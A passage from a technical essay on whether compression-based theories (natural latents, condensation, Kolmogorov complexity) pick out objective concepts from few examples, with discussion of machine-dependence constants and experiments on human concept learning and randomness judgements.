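But the number of instances still affects which concept the learners agree on. If the only two avocados in the data came from the same tree and were photographed in the same light, the natural latent includes the tree and the light as well as the fruit. Both learners would find that latent, so they would agree on "dark fruit from this tree in the evening" instead of "avocado".

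An avocado from another country would not simply correct them. Suppose its record shares 150 bits with the first two, which share a further 80 bits with each other because of the tree and the light. A Λ that includes the 80 bits fails redundancy, because the third record doesn't contain them, while a Λ that omits them fails mediation, because the first two records still have them in common. Including half of them fails each condition by about 40 bits. Even on a single machine, no natural latent exists over the three records unless we allow errors in the two conditions that add up to about 80 bits. More generally, a natural latent requires that all the instances share whatever any two of them share, and most collections of strings do not satisfy this.

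One reviewer of the algorithmic theorem said that it mainly lacked rigorous examples of such latents or proofs that they exist. The reviewer guessed that we could construct examples by choosing a complex program that halts on every input and running it on long random strings. With high probability, the program would be a natural latent of the outputs.

The records that begin with r fit this recipe, since the program prints r and then copies its input. But the program must also leave a recognisable pattern in every output. A program that flips the digits of its input wherever r has a 1 fails this condition. Its outputs are as patternless as its inputs, so no output reveals r, and using r to describe a record wastes 150 bits.

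We can easily build strings that meet this condition. Showing that records of real avocados meet it is much harder, because we would have to know the records' Kolmogorov complexities, which no algorithm computes.

### Which instances belong together?

A bar usually serves more than one kind of drink, so the learners also have to sort the drinks before they can summarise each kind. The test they use is whether two drinks share information:

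K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y).

If describing the drinks together takes no fewer bits than describing them separately, the test's result is about zero and they belong to different kinds. Suppose eight drinks form three groups (1, 2, 5 and 7; 3 and 4; 6 and 8), and drinks share information within each group but not across groups. Two learners who apply the test on the same machine must then find the same three kinds.

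The test can give different answers on different machines. The two records that begin with r score 650 + 650 − 1,150 = 150 bits on U, but 500 + 500 − 1,000 = 0 bits on V, which has r in its rules. The customer therefore puts them in one category and the bartender puts them in two.

The choice of machine can also make unrelated strings score as related. Suppose x and y are unrelated strings of 500 random bits, which score 500 + 500 − 1,000 = 0 on U. Suppose another machine has a built-in list of the positions where x and y differ. On that machine, a program that prints x needs only one more short instruction to print y, so the pair has a complexity of about 500 bits and scores 500 + 500 − 500 = 500, about the same as two identical strings would.

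The invariance theorem limits how much the score can shift. Switching from U to V can raise it by at most c + 2c′ bits and lower it by at most 2c + c′, because each of the three complexities can change separately. If both constants are 200 bits, the score can change by up to 600 bits in either direction. A pair that shares 150 bits on U could score anything from zero to 750 on V, but a pair that shares 20,000 bits would score at least 19,400 and still be grouped together.

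The test groups drinks by chains of links, so a small error can have a large effect. If the score mistakenly links one beer to one wine, all the beers and wines become a single kind. Missing a link is less serious for common drinks. A learner can recover the natural latent from any two instances that really belong together, so leaving out a few of a hundred beers changes little. But if a rare drink has only two instances, missing the link between them means the learner doesn't find that kind.

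Ordinary categories pose another difficulty because beer and wine share information, such as both being cold liquids in glasses. The scheme has to treat what all drinks have in common as background that both learners already know, and measure only what two drinks share beyond it.

### Agreement about predictions as a premise

The probabilistic version of natural latents avoids the machine constant. Wentworth and Lorell describe two agents, Alice and Bob, who each model the same environment. Their models contain *latent variables*, quantities that help explain the observations but are not observed directly, such as the bias of a coin. Alice wants to know whether she can express her latent variables in terms of Bob's without knowing what his are.

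A latent Λ mediates between observations X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once we know Λ. It is redundant if each observation alone determines it, or nearly does, leaving at most ε bits of uncertainty about Λ. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example of both. We can estimate it accurately from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed states of two distant chunks are unrelated.

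If Alice's latent meets both conditions, it is a function of any latent that Bob could use to explain how X₁ and X₂ are related. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially explains how the two are related. Alice's latent can be a function of whatever Bob chooses only if it is a function of X₁ and also of X₂, which is the redundancy condition. Without further assumptions about Bob, natural latents are the only ones guaranteed to be functions of his latent.

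The bounds in this version are explicit, so we can see how they change when data are scarce. In an example by Wentworth and Lorell, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether the median is heads or tails, and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The median contains one bit of information. Given the second batch, about 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain about the first batch's median. The theorem's bound is twice that, so the coin's bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

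If Carol tosses the coin only nine times in each batch, the same calculation gives an uncertainty of about 0.55 bits. The bound doubles this to 1.09 bits, which is more than the median contains, so it guarantees nothing. A tighter version, which Wentworth and Lorell leave as an exercise, removes the doubling but still leaves more than half of the bit undetermined. This happens without any change of language, because nine tosses provide too little information about the coin.

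How we group the data also matters. A single roll of a die gives almost no information about its bias, and the proven error bound grows with the number of separate observations. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend treating 1,000 rolls as two observations of 500 rolls each. Each observation then gives far more information about the bias, but six rolls would be too few for this to help much.

The probabilistic theorem also requires Alice and Bob to already assign exactly the same probabilities to the observations, though it allows for errors in mediation and redundancy. This premise is harder to satisfy when data are scarce, because two Solomonoff predictors with different machines come to agree only as data accumulate. If V's predictor gives the correct probabilities, the invariance theorem implies that someone who uses U's instead loses at most about c bits over an unlimited future.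 That loss need not be spread evenly. If c is 400 bits, all of it could fall on the first few avocados, and if the concept is rare, the learner may never see any more.

The premise is much more plausible when only labels are scarce. Alice and Bob may have watched the same fruit stalls for years and learned to predict them equally well without ever hearing the word "avocado". The theorem then applies to their unlabelled experience, and pointing at an avocado once can be enough to teach them the word. If neither has seen the fruit before, applying the theorem means assuming the agreement that a compression account was supposed to explain.

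### Notebooks at an information desk

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) has a similar aim but allows many concepts at once, each relevant to a different part of the data. Demski (2025) explains it in *Condensation* using the example of an information desk. The clerks keep the answers to visitors' questions in notebooks, and each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions together, a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The only thing to minimize is the amount of text the clerk has to fetch.

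This cost rewards a library with sensible divisions. Suppose that the two possible questions ask for the two records that begin with r.

| Arrangement | One question | Both questions |
|---|---|---|
| One notebook for r, one for the rest of each record | 650 | 1,150 |
| A complete notebook for each record | 650 | 1,300 |
| Everything in a single notebook | 1,150 | 1,150 |

Only the arrangement with a separate notebook for r reaches the minimum both times. Eisenstat calls a condensation perfect when the clerk never fetches more information than the answers contain. He proves that any two approximately perfect condensations of the same data approximately correspond, so people who organise the data well end up with similar concepts. In this small example, the shared notebook is the natural latent.

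In the algorithmic version, one notebook has every tag and explains how to read all the others. Demski compares this notebook to the machine constant in algorithmic information theory. A clerk who uses a different language may need a 400-bit interpreter in that notebook and must fetch it for every question. To count this clerk's library as approximately perfect by the original standard, we would have to tolerate an excess of at least 400 bits. But the library with a complete notebook for each record is never more than 150 bits over the minimum, so it would also qualify, even though it has no notebook for the shared concept.

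Eisenstat's published theory mainly uses probabilities, so it requires a shared distribution over the data, as the theorem about Alice and Bob does. It also requires a good condensation to exist, and Demski notes that in some cases none does, even approximately. For example, suppose there are three one-bit answers, where two are independent coin tosses and the third is whether the tosses match. Any two answers together contain two bits, so no two questions can share a notebook in a perfect library. The three separate notebooks would then contain three bits. But the three answers together contain only two, because any two determine the third, so no perfect library exists for them.

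Observations that carry little information are a problem for the algorithmic version. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* considers a random string in which 70 percent of the digits are ones. We would like one notebook to state the 70 percent and a small notebook to hold each digit. A digit carries only about 0.88 bits on average, but a notebook cannot hold less than one bit. For 1,000 digits, the small notebooks take 1,000 bits where about 881 would do, so stating the 70 percent saves nothing. We can drop that statement, or we can put 50 digits into each notebook, in which case the clerk must fetch about 44 bits to answer a question about one digit. A possible remedy is to have the top notebook assign probabilities to the contents of the others, and to use those probabilities to measure the others' sizes.

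*Research directions in condensation* proposes a less demanding standard, *almost perfect condensation*, which requires that a concept can be reconstructed from any sufficiently large group of the observations to which it is relevant. In the paper's example, several dice have unknown biases, and each observation is the sum of two rolls. A die's bias meets this standard if the die contributes to enough observations, but three are too few. A rare concept also fails to meet it unless each of the concept's instances is very informative.

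Two almost perfect condensations should match concept for concept if any two concepts are relevant to sufficiently different sets of observations. In the thousand photographs from one tree, "avocado" and "dark fruit from this tree" are relevant to exactly the same observations, so condensation would treat them as one concept. That is reasonable given such data, but the learners have not found "avocado". *Research directions in condensation* calls for less artificial examples of its conditions and leaves a full Kolmogorov complexity treatment to a later instalment.

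### Who divides the world into instances?

All these theories start from data that someone has already divided into parts. The customer and the bartender agree on what counts as one drink, Alice and Bob agree on X₁ and X₂, and the clerks have a fixed list of questions. One objection to the natural abstraction work, made in a published critique, is that its definitions depend on this division.

The critics' example is a pair of particles that are either both on the left or both on the right. If we record the two positions, we can infer from either one which side the other particle is on, so the positions share information. But we could also record the pair's centre of mass and the distance between the particles. If these vary independently, they share no information, though they describe the same state. Physicists use both descriptions. The concept "which side the pair is on" is therefore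 redundant in the first description but not in the second.

Wentworth replied that the structure of physics strongly favours some divisions over others. Causes act locally, and a mind receives its evidence from particular places at particular times. A variable that mixed the states of five distant patches of space would be an unnatural unit for any such mind. He agreed that each patch can be described in many ways, but argued that the choice doesn't matter, because redescribing a patch on its own doesn't change the information it shares with other patches.

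The critics were only partly persuaded. They objected that a centre of mass is a reasonable way to describe many particles, even though it mixes all of them. They also doubted that we can separate local rewritings from global ones so neatly, because a long series of small rewritings in overlapping neighbourhoods can mix distant variables.

Wentworth's reply works well for drinks on a bar, because each glass is in a different place and no sensible observer would treat half of one glass and half of another as a unit. It is weaker for concepts whose instances are not objects in space, such as the rule that excludes "donate" from one of two sentence patterns. Physics does not determine whether an instance of that rule is a sentence, a conversation or a speaker's whole lifetime of use.

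His point about rewriting patches separately also needs a qualification for short strings. A recording format with a 50-bit conversion rule can change a record's complexity by about 50 bits, and the score for a pair can change by more because it combines three complexities. A change of that size would hardly affect a pair that shares 20,000 bits, but it could remove much of a 150-bit concept.

When a concept has few instances, how the data are divided into observations can determine whether there is anything to compare. For example, two learners might have only one photograph, of a bowl holding three avocados. If the whole photograph is one observation, there is no second instance, and neither learner can look for a natural latent. If each avocado is an observation, there are three instances, and they may share thousands of bits. Learners with a hundred other photographs of avocados could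 compare those instead.

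## Does background knowledge make the constant smaller?

A person who meets an avocado for the first time already knows about other fruit, colours, trees and markets, and this knowledge shortens the description of whatever is new. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, use this to answer the objection about short data. They accept that for any short string and any continuation of it, someone can choose a universal machine that predicts that continuation. They propose putting everything the learner already knows in front of the string. In the extreme case this prefix would contain all of science, and the combined string would be so long that they expect the choice of machine to have little effect on the predictions.

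Whether the remedy works depends less on the length of the background than on what it contains and who has it.

### Finding the other language in the data

Suppose that Ursula measures description length on machine U and Victor on machine V, and that both can consult the same background data D. Victor's shortest program for printing x with the help of D is q, which has K_V(x|D) bits. Ursula can run q if she first obtains an interpreter for V, which we can call I. Let p be her shortest program for producing I from D, with K_U(I|D) bits. A fixed routine on U can run p, give q and D to the resulting interpreter, and print x. If the routine takes a bits, then

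K_U(x|D) ≤ K_V(x|D) + K_U(I|D) + a.

Without D, Ursula would have to write out the whole interpreter. With D, she needs only enough bits to find or reconstruct it.

The saving can be very large. Suppose D is a library of a billion characters that includes a 10,000-bit (1,250-character) interpreter for V. Ursula needs about 30 bits to state where the interpreter begins and 11 to state its length, so about 40 bits replace 10,000. The routine adds its own length. Chaitin's routine for joining two programs took 56 bits, so a total of about 100 bits is a reasonable guess.

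D can also supply the interpreter without containing a copy of it. Suppose that Ursula's notation takes one more bit than Victor's for each concept she knows, and that an interpreter for V takes 400 bits. Once she knows more than 400 concepts, the shortest description of her knowledge on U starts with the interpreter and continues in Victor's notation. Given D, identifying a shortest program for D takes only a few multiples of log₂ K(D) bits, and that program contains the interpreter. So when Ursula later comes across a rare concept, she will not need many more bits for it than Victor does.

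Background knowledge helps most when experience with common concepts has settled which language to use for a rare one. But this requires one language to describe the common concepts better than the other. If Ursula's notation is as good as Victor's for everything she has met so far, she has no reason to adopt his, and they will each describe the rare concept in their own notation.

Background knowledge also shortens the descriptions of the concepts, so the margin between two candidates can shrink along with the constant. Suppose that, for someone who knows nothing, "avocado" takes 60 bits to describe and "dark fruit from this tree" takes 75. For someone who knows about fruit, colours and trees, they take 20 and 24, so the margin falls from 15 bits to 4. Even if the same knowledge cuts the constant from 10,000 bits to 100, the constant is still 25 times the margin.

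### What if the learners know different things?

A large D does not help if it has nothing to do with V. Ursula could not work out a LISP interpreter from a million photographs of fruit. Similarly, if V has 400 coin tosses written into its rules and the tosses had no connection with D, the chance that D saves Ursula more than 20 of those 400 bits is less than one in a million, by the usual counting argument.

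The inequality also assumes that Ursula and Victor have the same D. If Victor's background is a different string, D′, then q may rely on anything in D′, and Ursula has to reconstruct that as well as the interpreter:

K_U(x|D) ≤ K_V(x|D′) + K_U(I, D′|D) + a.

If D′ is Victor's memory of his own life, Ursula's memory lacks most of it, so the middle term could be millions of bits. Victor's program may use only a small part of D′, which would make the true difference much smaller, but the inequality does not account for this.

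Knowledge that only one learner has can create a constant where there was none. Suppose a botanist and a tourist both use U, but only the botanist knows D, a body of plant science with a complexity of a million bits. The botanist's description lengths are K_U(x|D). These are the ordinary complexities for a machine W that runs U's programs with D always available, so the botanist is in effect using a different language from the tourist. The constant between W and U is about a million bits, because W can print D with a very short program and U cannot. Background knowledge therefore reduces the constant between people who share it and increases it between people who do not.

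Ursula and Victor could hold different strings even if they had watched the same fruit stall for years, because they might encode what they saw differently, as physicists can with Müller's box of gas.

For programming languages, the conditions are easy to meet. Programmers can read the same manuals, and published source code includes interpreters for most of the languages they use. The equivalent is less clear for two people whose "languages" are the ways their brains store concepts, because neither has a specification of the other's brain. Years of conversation may imply a good deal about that specification, but nobody knows how many bits would still be missing.

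### The constant over a lifetime

So far the learners have consulted D as a reference work. D can also be placed in front of the new data, as the earlier part of one long sequence of observations. Rathmanner and Hutter recommend this when D consists of past observations, and recommend supplying D as a separate input when it is a partial hypothesis that the learner trusts. They consider the two methods nearly equivalent in theory. Treating D as earlier observations lets us ask how much the choice of machine can worsen a learner's performance over its whole lifetime.

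Let M_U(x) be the algorithmic probability that Solomonoff's predictor on U gives to an output beginning with x. If V prints x when given q, then U prints x when given a c-bit interpreter followed by q. A V-program that contributes 2^(−|q|) to M_V(x) therefore has a counterpart that contributes 2^(−c−|q|) to M_U(x). Adding these contributions together gives

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) M_V(x).

The inequality can be restated in terms of mistakes by measuring a predictor's loss in bits. When something happens to which the predictor gave probability p, its loss is −log₂ p, the number of bits a code would use. The probabilities along a sequence multiply, so the losses add, and the predictor's total loss on x is −log₂ M(x). Taking logarithms of the inequality then shows that Ursula's total loss is never more than c bits above Victor's, however long the sequence is.

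Sterkenburg gives the general form of this result. If a predictor averages the predictions of a pool and gives the i-th member an initial weight of w(i), its total loss on any finite sequence exceeds that member's by at most −log₂ w(i) bits. For a weight of 2^(−400), the excess is at most 400 bits. The bound holds no matter what process produces the sequence.

Suppose c is 400 bits and Ursula learns 1,000 concepts in her life. Her choice of machine then adds at most 0.4 bits per concept on average. The same is true of descriptions, because a single program that describes all 1,000 concepts needs only one copy of the interpreter. Adding 400 bits for each concept would overstate the total overhead by a factor of 1,000.

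This is a strong reply to the worry that the choice of language makes learning hopeless in general. If Ursula never predicts better than Victor on any concept, she can lose an extra 20 bits or more on at most 20 of the 1,000 concepts. An extra 20 bits would make no difference for a concept she meets every day.

But the bound allows all 400 bits to fall on one rare concept. Suppose that V, like the bartender's machine, is U with a patternless string r of slightly fewer than 400 bits built into its rules, and that every record of an avocado begins with r. Ursula and Victor predict everything equally well until they see their first avocado, on which Ursula loses almost 400 bits more than Victor. She predicts the second about as well as he does, because a short program can now copy r from her experience. The extra loss occurs only once, but it falls on the first avocado, which may be the only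 one she ever sees.

Ursula can lose more than c bits to Victor on a single concept, because the bound applies to the running total and she may already have been ahead. If she had gained 300 bits on him before she saw an avocado, she could lose 700 on that concept and finish 400 behind. Her lead can never exceed c′, so she can lose at most c + c′ on one concept.

### Does a long past use up the constant?

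If Ursula is already 350 bits behind Victor after D, she can fall only another 50 bits behind, because the constant is 400 bits. But if the two have predicted D equally well, she can still fall the full 400 bits behind, whether D has a thousand digits or a billion.

A relative of Neth's "gruesome" machine shows how this could happen. It runs U's programs but flips every digit of the output after the billionth. Since "a billion" takes only a few bits to state, the constant between this machine and U is small. The program that prints zeros forever on U prints a billion zeros and then ones on the new machine, so even with a billion zeros as background, the two machines still predict different next digits.

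Rathmanner and Hutter would object that nobody should use a machine with such a strange bias, but that argument is separate from the one about length. The length of the data is enough on its own only if we choose the machines before seeing the data. Someone who has the data first can always build a machine to suit it, even if the data contains all of science.

Rathmanner and Hutter also discuss a bound on future errors that depends on what the past contains. They measure the error at each step by the distance between the learner's probabilities and the true ones, on a scale where it cannot exceed 2. If μ is the true process and the learner has seen n observations, the expected total of all later errors is at most

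(K(μ | the past) + K(n)) · ln 2 + a constant.

In one example, the same complicated picture appears again and again, and describing it takes about a million bits. Before the learner has seen the picture, the bound on its total error is in the hundreds of thousands. After one copy, the bound on its future error is tiny, because a short program can repeat what the learner has already seen. A single instance can therefore be enough when it contains everything that later instances will show.

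The bound is much weaker when the learner's past data do not include the concept. Suppose a learner knows everything about a market stall except avocados, and describing them takes 60 more bits in one language and 260 in another. The bound on future errors is then at least 42 in the first language and 180 in the second. If each avocado counts as one observation and the learner will meet only two, the errors on them can total at most 4 anyway, so neither bound is useful for predicting how well this learner will do.

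Rathmanner and Hutter concede that Solomonoff's method may do worse than others on short sequences and specific problems, because most of its guarantees involve constants that may make it optimal only in the long run. They call previous or common knowledge an automatic remedy. This remedy works better the more that knowledge bears on the new concept, so it is least effective for a concept unlike anything the learner knows.

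### Few labels or little data?

The reply from background knowledge is most convincing when the learner already has the concept and lacks only the word for it. If a new word applies to some of the 20 items on a stall, there are 2^20, or about a million, ways to choose which items it covers. A learner who considered all of them equally likely would learn nothing about the 20th item from being told whether the word covers each of the other 19.

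A learner with years of unlabelled experience might consider only 30 of these groupings plausible, and five bits are enough to pick one of 30. If someone points at an avocado and says "avocado", that rules out every grouping without that avocado. Perhaps only avocados, fruit, green things and things sold by weight remain. If the learner already has words for the other three and assumes the new word isn't a synonym for any of those, one example is enough to teach them what "avocado" means.

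The choice of language still affects how the learner gets from experience to the list of 30. The program that extracts the list from D may be long, and its length may differ between U and V by hundreds of bits. The learner needs that program only once for all the words that refer to groupings on the list, so the lifetime argument works well here. But if Ursula and Victor extract different lists, one example could teach them different meanings, and no amount of agreement about the word itself would show that they had found the same grouping.

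More labels do not help when the learner has too little data about the thing itself. If a hundred people point at one avocado and say its name, their labels give no evidence about whether a fruit from another country is also an avocado, because they are all consistent with the word meaning "dark fruit from this tree".

When a learner has seen only one avocado, experience with other fruit can supply some of the missing evidence. Someone who has found that plums, peaches and pears differ in their stones and flesh, whichever tree they come from, has reason to expect the same of avocados. This experience can make "avocado" shorter to describe than "dark fruit from this tree" before the learner has seen a second one. If the regularity is strong enough and both Ursula and Victor have observed it, it can outweigh the difference between their languages.

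Background knowledge helps more when the new concept closely resembles ones the learner already knows. A learner can use knowledge of plums to decide which properties of an avocado to generalise, but that knowledge is of very little help in deciding which properties matter in a rule of grammar. For that, they would need experience of other grammar rules.

### Is the choice of machine a statement of knowledge?

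According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), Solomonoff thought subjectivity was both desirable and necessary in algorithmic probability, so he did not see the dependence on a machine as a defect. The paper reports that he once found a universal machine he considered objective, but dismissed it because it contained no prior information. On this view, choosing a machine is a legitimate way for learners to state what they already know, much as a language may have a short word for avocados because its speakers have had reason to talk about them.

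Building D into the rules of the language, as in the botanist's machine W, is mathematically sound because it produces the same description lengths as having D available as data. Rathmanner and Hutter make a similar point about probabilities. Someone who has drawn ten black balls from an urn can see themselves as ten draws into an experiment, or as starting a new one with a prior that favours black, and will make the same predictions either way. Sterkenburg describes an equivalence between choosing a universal machine and choosing the initial weights of a universal mixture, so a choice of machine is a choice of prior.

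This is a good answer for someone who wants to predict well. A botanist has no reason to set aside plant science when studying a new fruit, and a machine that ignored it would make worse predictions.

Treating the choice of machine as an expression of its user's beliefs concedes the subjectivity that the objection was about. A compression account was supposed to identify the better concepts without appealing to anybody's purposes or vocabulary. If a machine expresses beliefs, then a machine with a one-bit program for "avocado or bicycle" expresses one too, and the theory provides no grounds for calling that belief a mistake. Two people with different machines would disagree about which concepts are real, and each would be right by their own standard.

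A defender could argue that the knowledge in a language must come from evidence, so the people who gave avocados a short word should be able to produce the observations that led them to do so. They can then move those observations from the machine into D, where others can examine and share them. This separates what the learners have found out from the arbitrary features of their notation, and the conditional bound applies to everyone who accepts D.

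After the learners have moved all their evidence into D, they still need a machine to read it. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that a learner needs an objective prior before making any observations, since there is nothing yet on which to base a subjective one. Solomonoff's defence does not cover this starting machine, because the machine is meant to contain no knowledge. Ursula and Victor could agree on every observation ever made and still have started from different machines, and the whole difference in bits between those machines could apply to the next rare concept they meet.

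## What do experiments on learning from few examples show?

We could specify Ursula's and Victor's machines as we liked, but we can't directly observe a person's description language. We may be able to infer it from how the person generalises. A learner who prefers rules that are short in their own language should guess those rules first and make the mistakes those rules imply. They should also need more examples to learn concepts that take a long description in that language. Several research groups have tried to infer the language from people's guesses and mistakes.

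### Which logical operations do people use?

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, taught 1,596 people the meaning of an invented alien word, "wudsy". Each participant saw 25 sets of one to five objects that differed in shape, colour and size, and judged which objects in each set were wudsy. After each set, the correct answers appeared and stayed on the screen while the participant judged the next one. The word had 108 possible meanings, ranging from "blue" to "same shape as exactly one other blue object".

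Candidate languages make different predictions about which meanings are hard to learn. In a language with "and", "or" and "not", the concept "red or square" takes one operation, but "red or square, not both" takes five: "(red and not square) or (not red and square)". In a language that also has a word for exclusive "or", each concept takes one operation, so the two should be equally easy. In a footnote, Piantadosi and colleagues write that Kolmogorov complexity, which is arbitrary only up to an additive constant, comes close to resolving this dependence on vocabulary. But their method relies on differences as small as four operations, which are well within such a constant.

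They compared the languages on the concepts that need only simple logic of this kind. Each concept had two sequences of examples. They fitted each language, including how readily learners use each operation, to people's responses to one sequence and then scored its predictions for the other. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the responses, so a score closer to zero is better.

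| Model of the learner | Score | Variation in responses explained |
|---|---|---|
| "And", "or", "not", "implies", "if and only if" | −16,297 | 88% |
| The same without "implies" | −16,305 | 88% |
| Only lists of alternatives, each a conjunction of features | −16,344 | 89% |
| "And", "or", "not" | −16,427 | 87% |
| Only "not both" | −16,816 | 84% |
| All five operations, but no preference for short rules | −19,122 | 77% |
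| No rules, only similarity to earlier examples | −23,634 | 55% |

These results are strong evidence that people form rules and prefer short ones, but weaker evidence about which language the rules are short in. Removing the preference for short rules lowers the explained variation from 88 to 77 percent, while restricting the learner to a language built from "not both" lowers it only to 84 percent. A researcher who had tested only that language would probably have considered the fit good.

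Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) had already found good agreement with people's judgements using a more plausible language. Their paper, *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, assumed that people express rules as lists of alternatives, as in the third row of the table. In the later comparison, a statistical test found no reliable difference between that language and three others, and the ranking of the four changed when Piantadosi and colleagues repeated the calculation.

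The test did reject "not both" as the only operation, although that language can express everything that "and", "or" and "not" can. In it, "A or B" becomes "not both (not both A and A) and (not both B and B)". This writes A and B twice each, so a rule with several nested operations can become many times longer, rather than longer by a fixed amount. A universal language avoids this by letting its user define "or" once and reuse it. Someone born with only "not both" could have done the same in childhood, and as an adult would behave like a person born with "or". Piantadosi and colleagues allow for this, saying that an adult's basic operations may include some learned earlier in life. The experiment is therefore evidence about which basic operations adults use, but not about where those operations came from.

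With all 108 concepts, the differences between languages were larger. The best language could also express that some object, every object or at most one object has a given property. It explained 66 percent of the variation, compared with 58 percent for the five logical operations alone. That comparison includes concepts such as "another object has the same colour", which the simpler language cannot express. But allowing rules about properties in general, such as "there is a colour that every object has", made the predictions worse in all eight pairs of languages that differed only in this respect. Piantadosi and colleagues conclude that people don't naturally look for such rules in a task like this one, although they can understand them.

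The model predicts the average response of everyone who saw the same examples. It assumes that all the participants share a language, so its success can't show that they do.

### Sequences that are meant to look random

In *LT2C2*, Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013) were interested in differences between individuals. They call the choice of machine "a fundamental problem" for short sequences, so they designed a small language that they thought would suit people. It has two instructions. One prints a digit and adds 1 to the program's length, and the other repeats something n times and adds log₁₀ n. A program for 1001001001 has length 10 if it spells the sequence out, but only about 3.8 if it prints a 1 and then repeats "two 0s and a 1" three times.

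The language is deliberately weak. Its programs cannot calculate the digits of π, so the digits count as patternless, as they would for most people. The weakness also lets a computer find the shortest program for any sequence. The invariance theorem does not apply to the language because it cannot simulate other languages.

Romano and colleagues asked 38 people to produce random sequences by pressing one of two keys 120 times in each of four rounds. All had programming experience and had studied the theory of randomness, so they avoided the beginner's mistake of alternating too often. Their sequences still had an average complexity of 48.4 in the small language, compared with 53.0 for a computer's pseudo-random numbers and 53.9 for digits from atmospheric noise. The difference between the computer and atmospheric noise was also larger than chance would easily explain, but it was only about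 a fifth of the gap between people and the computer.

The researchers also used the language to predict each key press from the ones before it, by choosing the continuation with the shortest program. The predictions were right 56.2 percent of the time. When the researchers adjusted the model's settings to fit each person, accuracy rose to 58.1 percent, which they take as a sign that each person has a somewhat different language. They fitted the settings to the first 80 presses of a sequence and tested them on the last 80. In a sequence of 120, these stretches share 40 presses, so the test was not fully independent. But the same procedure did not significantly improve predictions for the random controls, so the overlap probably does not explain the whole gain.

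The experiment tested only one language. Participants produced too many stretches like 1010 and too many runs of three or four identical digits, and a table of these habits might have predicted their key presses just as well as the language did. The results show that a language of printing and repeating captures some of the patterns people produce, but they don't show that people think in it.

In *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014), Gauvrit, Singmann and colleagues asked 34 adults to write ten letters, using only A, B, C and D, that would look as random as possible. They measured each string's complexity by how often small Turing machines print it, the method Soler-Toscano and colleagues had used for binary strings. By this measure, people's strings had a higher average complexity than the set of all possible patterns, because people avoided the simple ones.

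The results of the two experiments can both be true, since the experiments differ in sequence length, alphabet and participants. Someone who avoids obvious patterns for ten letters may still fall into habits over 120 key presses. But the experiments also used different description languages, and neither experiment's sequences were scored in the other's language, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results is due to the people and how much to the measure.

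The differences in complexity that decide such experiments can be very small. Gauvrit and colleagues compare two results of eight coin tosses, HTHTHTHT and HTHHTHTT. If chance and some unknown mechanism were equally likely beforehand, their method gives a 27 percent probability that the first came from chance and a 56 percent probability that the second did. This agrees with most people's intuition, but the two strings differ in complexity by only about 1.7 bits. A language that made the first string's shortest description two bits longer, without changing the second's, would make the first string the more likely of the two to have come from chance.

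In another of their experiments, one man judged whether each of 200 strings looked random. With each extra bit of complexity, the odds that he would say yes rose by a factor of 6.7. If his language gave a string a complexity two bits different from the one theirs gave, their prediction of those odds would be wrong by a factor of about 45. The experiment shows that their measure tracks this one man's judgements, but it doesn't show that another measure would do worse, because it tested only one.

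Gauvrit and colleagues accept that different machines can rank short strings differently by complexity, but they regard their measure as objective because it averages over many machines. They also compared versions of the measure for alphabets of different sizes. For binary strings of up to 11 digits, the correlations between versions were at least 0.97, but the strings varied in length, and longer strings tend to be more complex by any measure. Among 844 strings that all had 12 symbols, the correlation between the four-symbol and nine-symbol versions fell to 0.88. That is still high, but the rankings differ somewhat even though both versions use the same kind of machine.

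### What does a well-chosen language supply?

The best-known demonstration of learning from one example used handwritten characters. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) described each character as a program for drawing it. The program specifies the pen strokes, the smaller movements that make up each stroke, and how the strokes connect. The model used 30 alphabets to learn which movements and connections are common. It was then given one drawing of an unfamiliar character and had to find another person's drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. The model chose wrongly 3.3 percent of the time, and people 4.5 percent.

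Much of the model's success came from its language. The researchers built in the idea that characters consist of pen strokes, and the model learned the typical strokes from the 30 alphabets. In such a language, a plausible new letter has a short description and a random scatter of dots has a very long one, so a single drawing is enough to exclude most alternatives. The drawing also shows the shape and position of every stroke, so this one example can provide far more information than a coin toss.

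When the same three researchers reviewed progress in 2019, they found that other groups had done well at recognising characters, though often on easier versions of the task. Related tasks, such as drawing new examples, had seen less progress. Other researchers tried to have a program learn the language itself. *DreamCoder*, a program published by Ellis, Wong and colleagues in 2021, solves a collection of problems and looks for fragments that its solutions share. It adds a fragment to its language if doing so reduces the combined length of the language and the solutions. Starting from a few basic LISP operations, it reinvented standard tools such as applying a function to every item in a list.

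This resembles Ursula's adoption of Victor's notation after it proved shorter for enough common concepts. It has the same limitation, because the learned language depends on the problems the program was trained on and the operations it started with. For example, a system trained on lists would not be expected to learn a short word for a pen stroke.

### Would a shared language be a privileged one?

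If further experiments showed that all adults use nearly the same language, that would explain why the customer and the bartender agree about drinks after one example. But people could share a language because they have similar brains, upbringings and needs, so this finding would not show that their language describes the world better than others. A population with a short word for the exclusive "or" would learn "red or square, not both" more easily than we do, and would not be wrong to find it simple. Engineers, for example, have good reason to treat "not both" (NAND) as basic, because they can build every logical circuit from NAND gates alone.

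A good fit also cannot identify a unique language, even for people. Using the table construction, a designer can give each of the 108 concepts the length that best matches how hard people found it. Such a language might also do well in the test that Piantadosi and colleagues used, because the second sequence of examples taught the same concepts as the first, and a concept's average difficulty was similar in both. The language would fail on a 109th concept, because the table contains no information about it. Predicting how people learn new concepts would therefore be a harder test of a language than predicting their responses to new examples of old ones.

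Even that test could not distinguish two languages whose description lengths match for every combination of shape, colour and size but differ by 200 bits for "avocado".

### Retraining the same artificial learner

With artificial learners, researchers can compare concepts directly instead of inferring them from behaviour. A *sparse autoencoder* is a neural network that learns a dictionary of features from a language model's internal activity and represents each state of the model as a combination of a few features. This resembles a two-part code, since all states share the dictionary and each state needs only a short list of entries, although the training does not measure program length.

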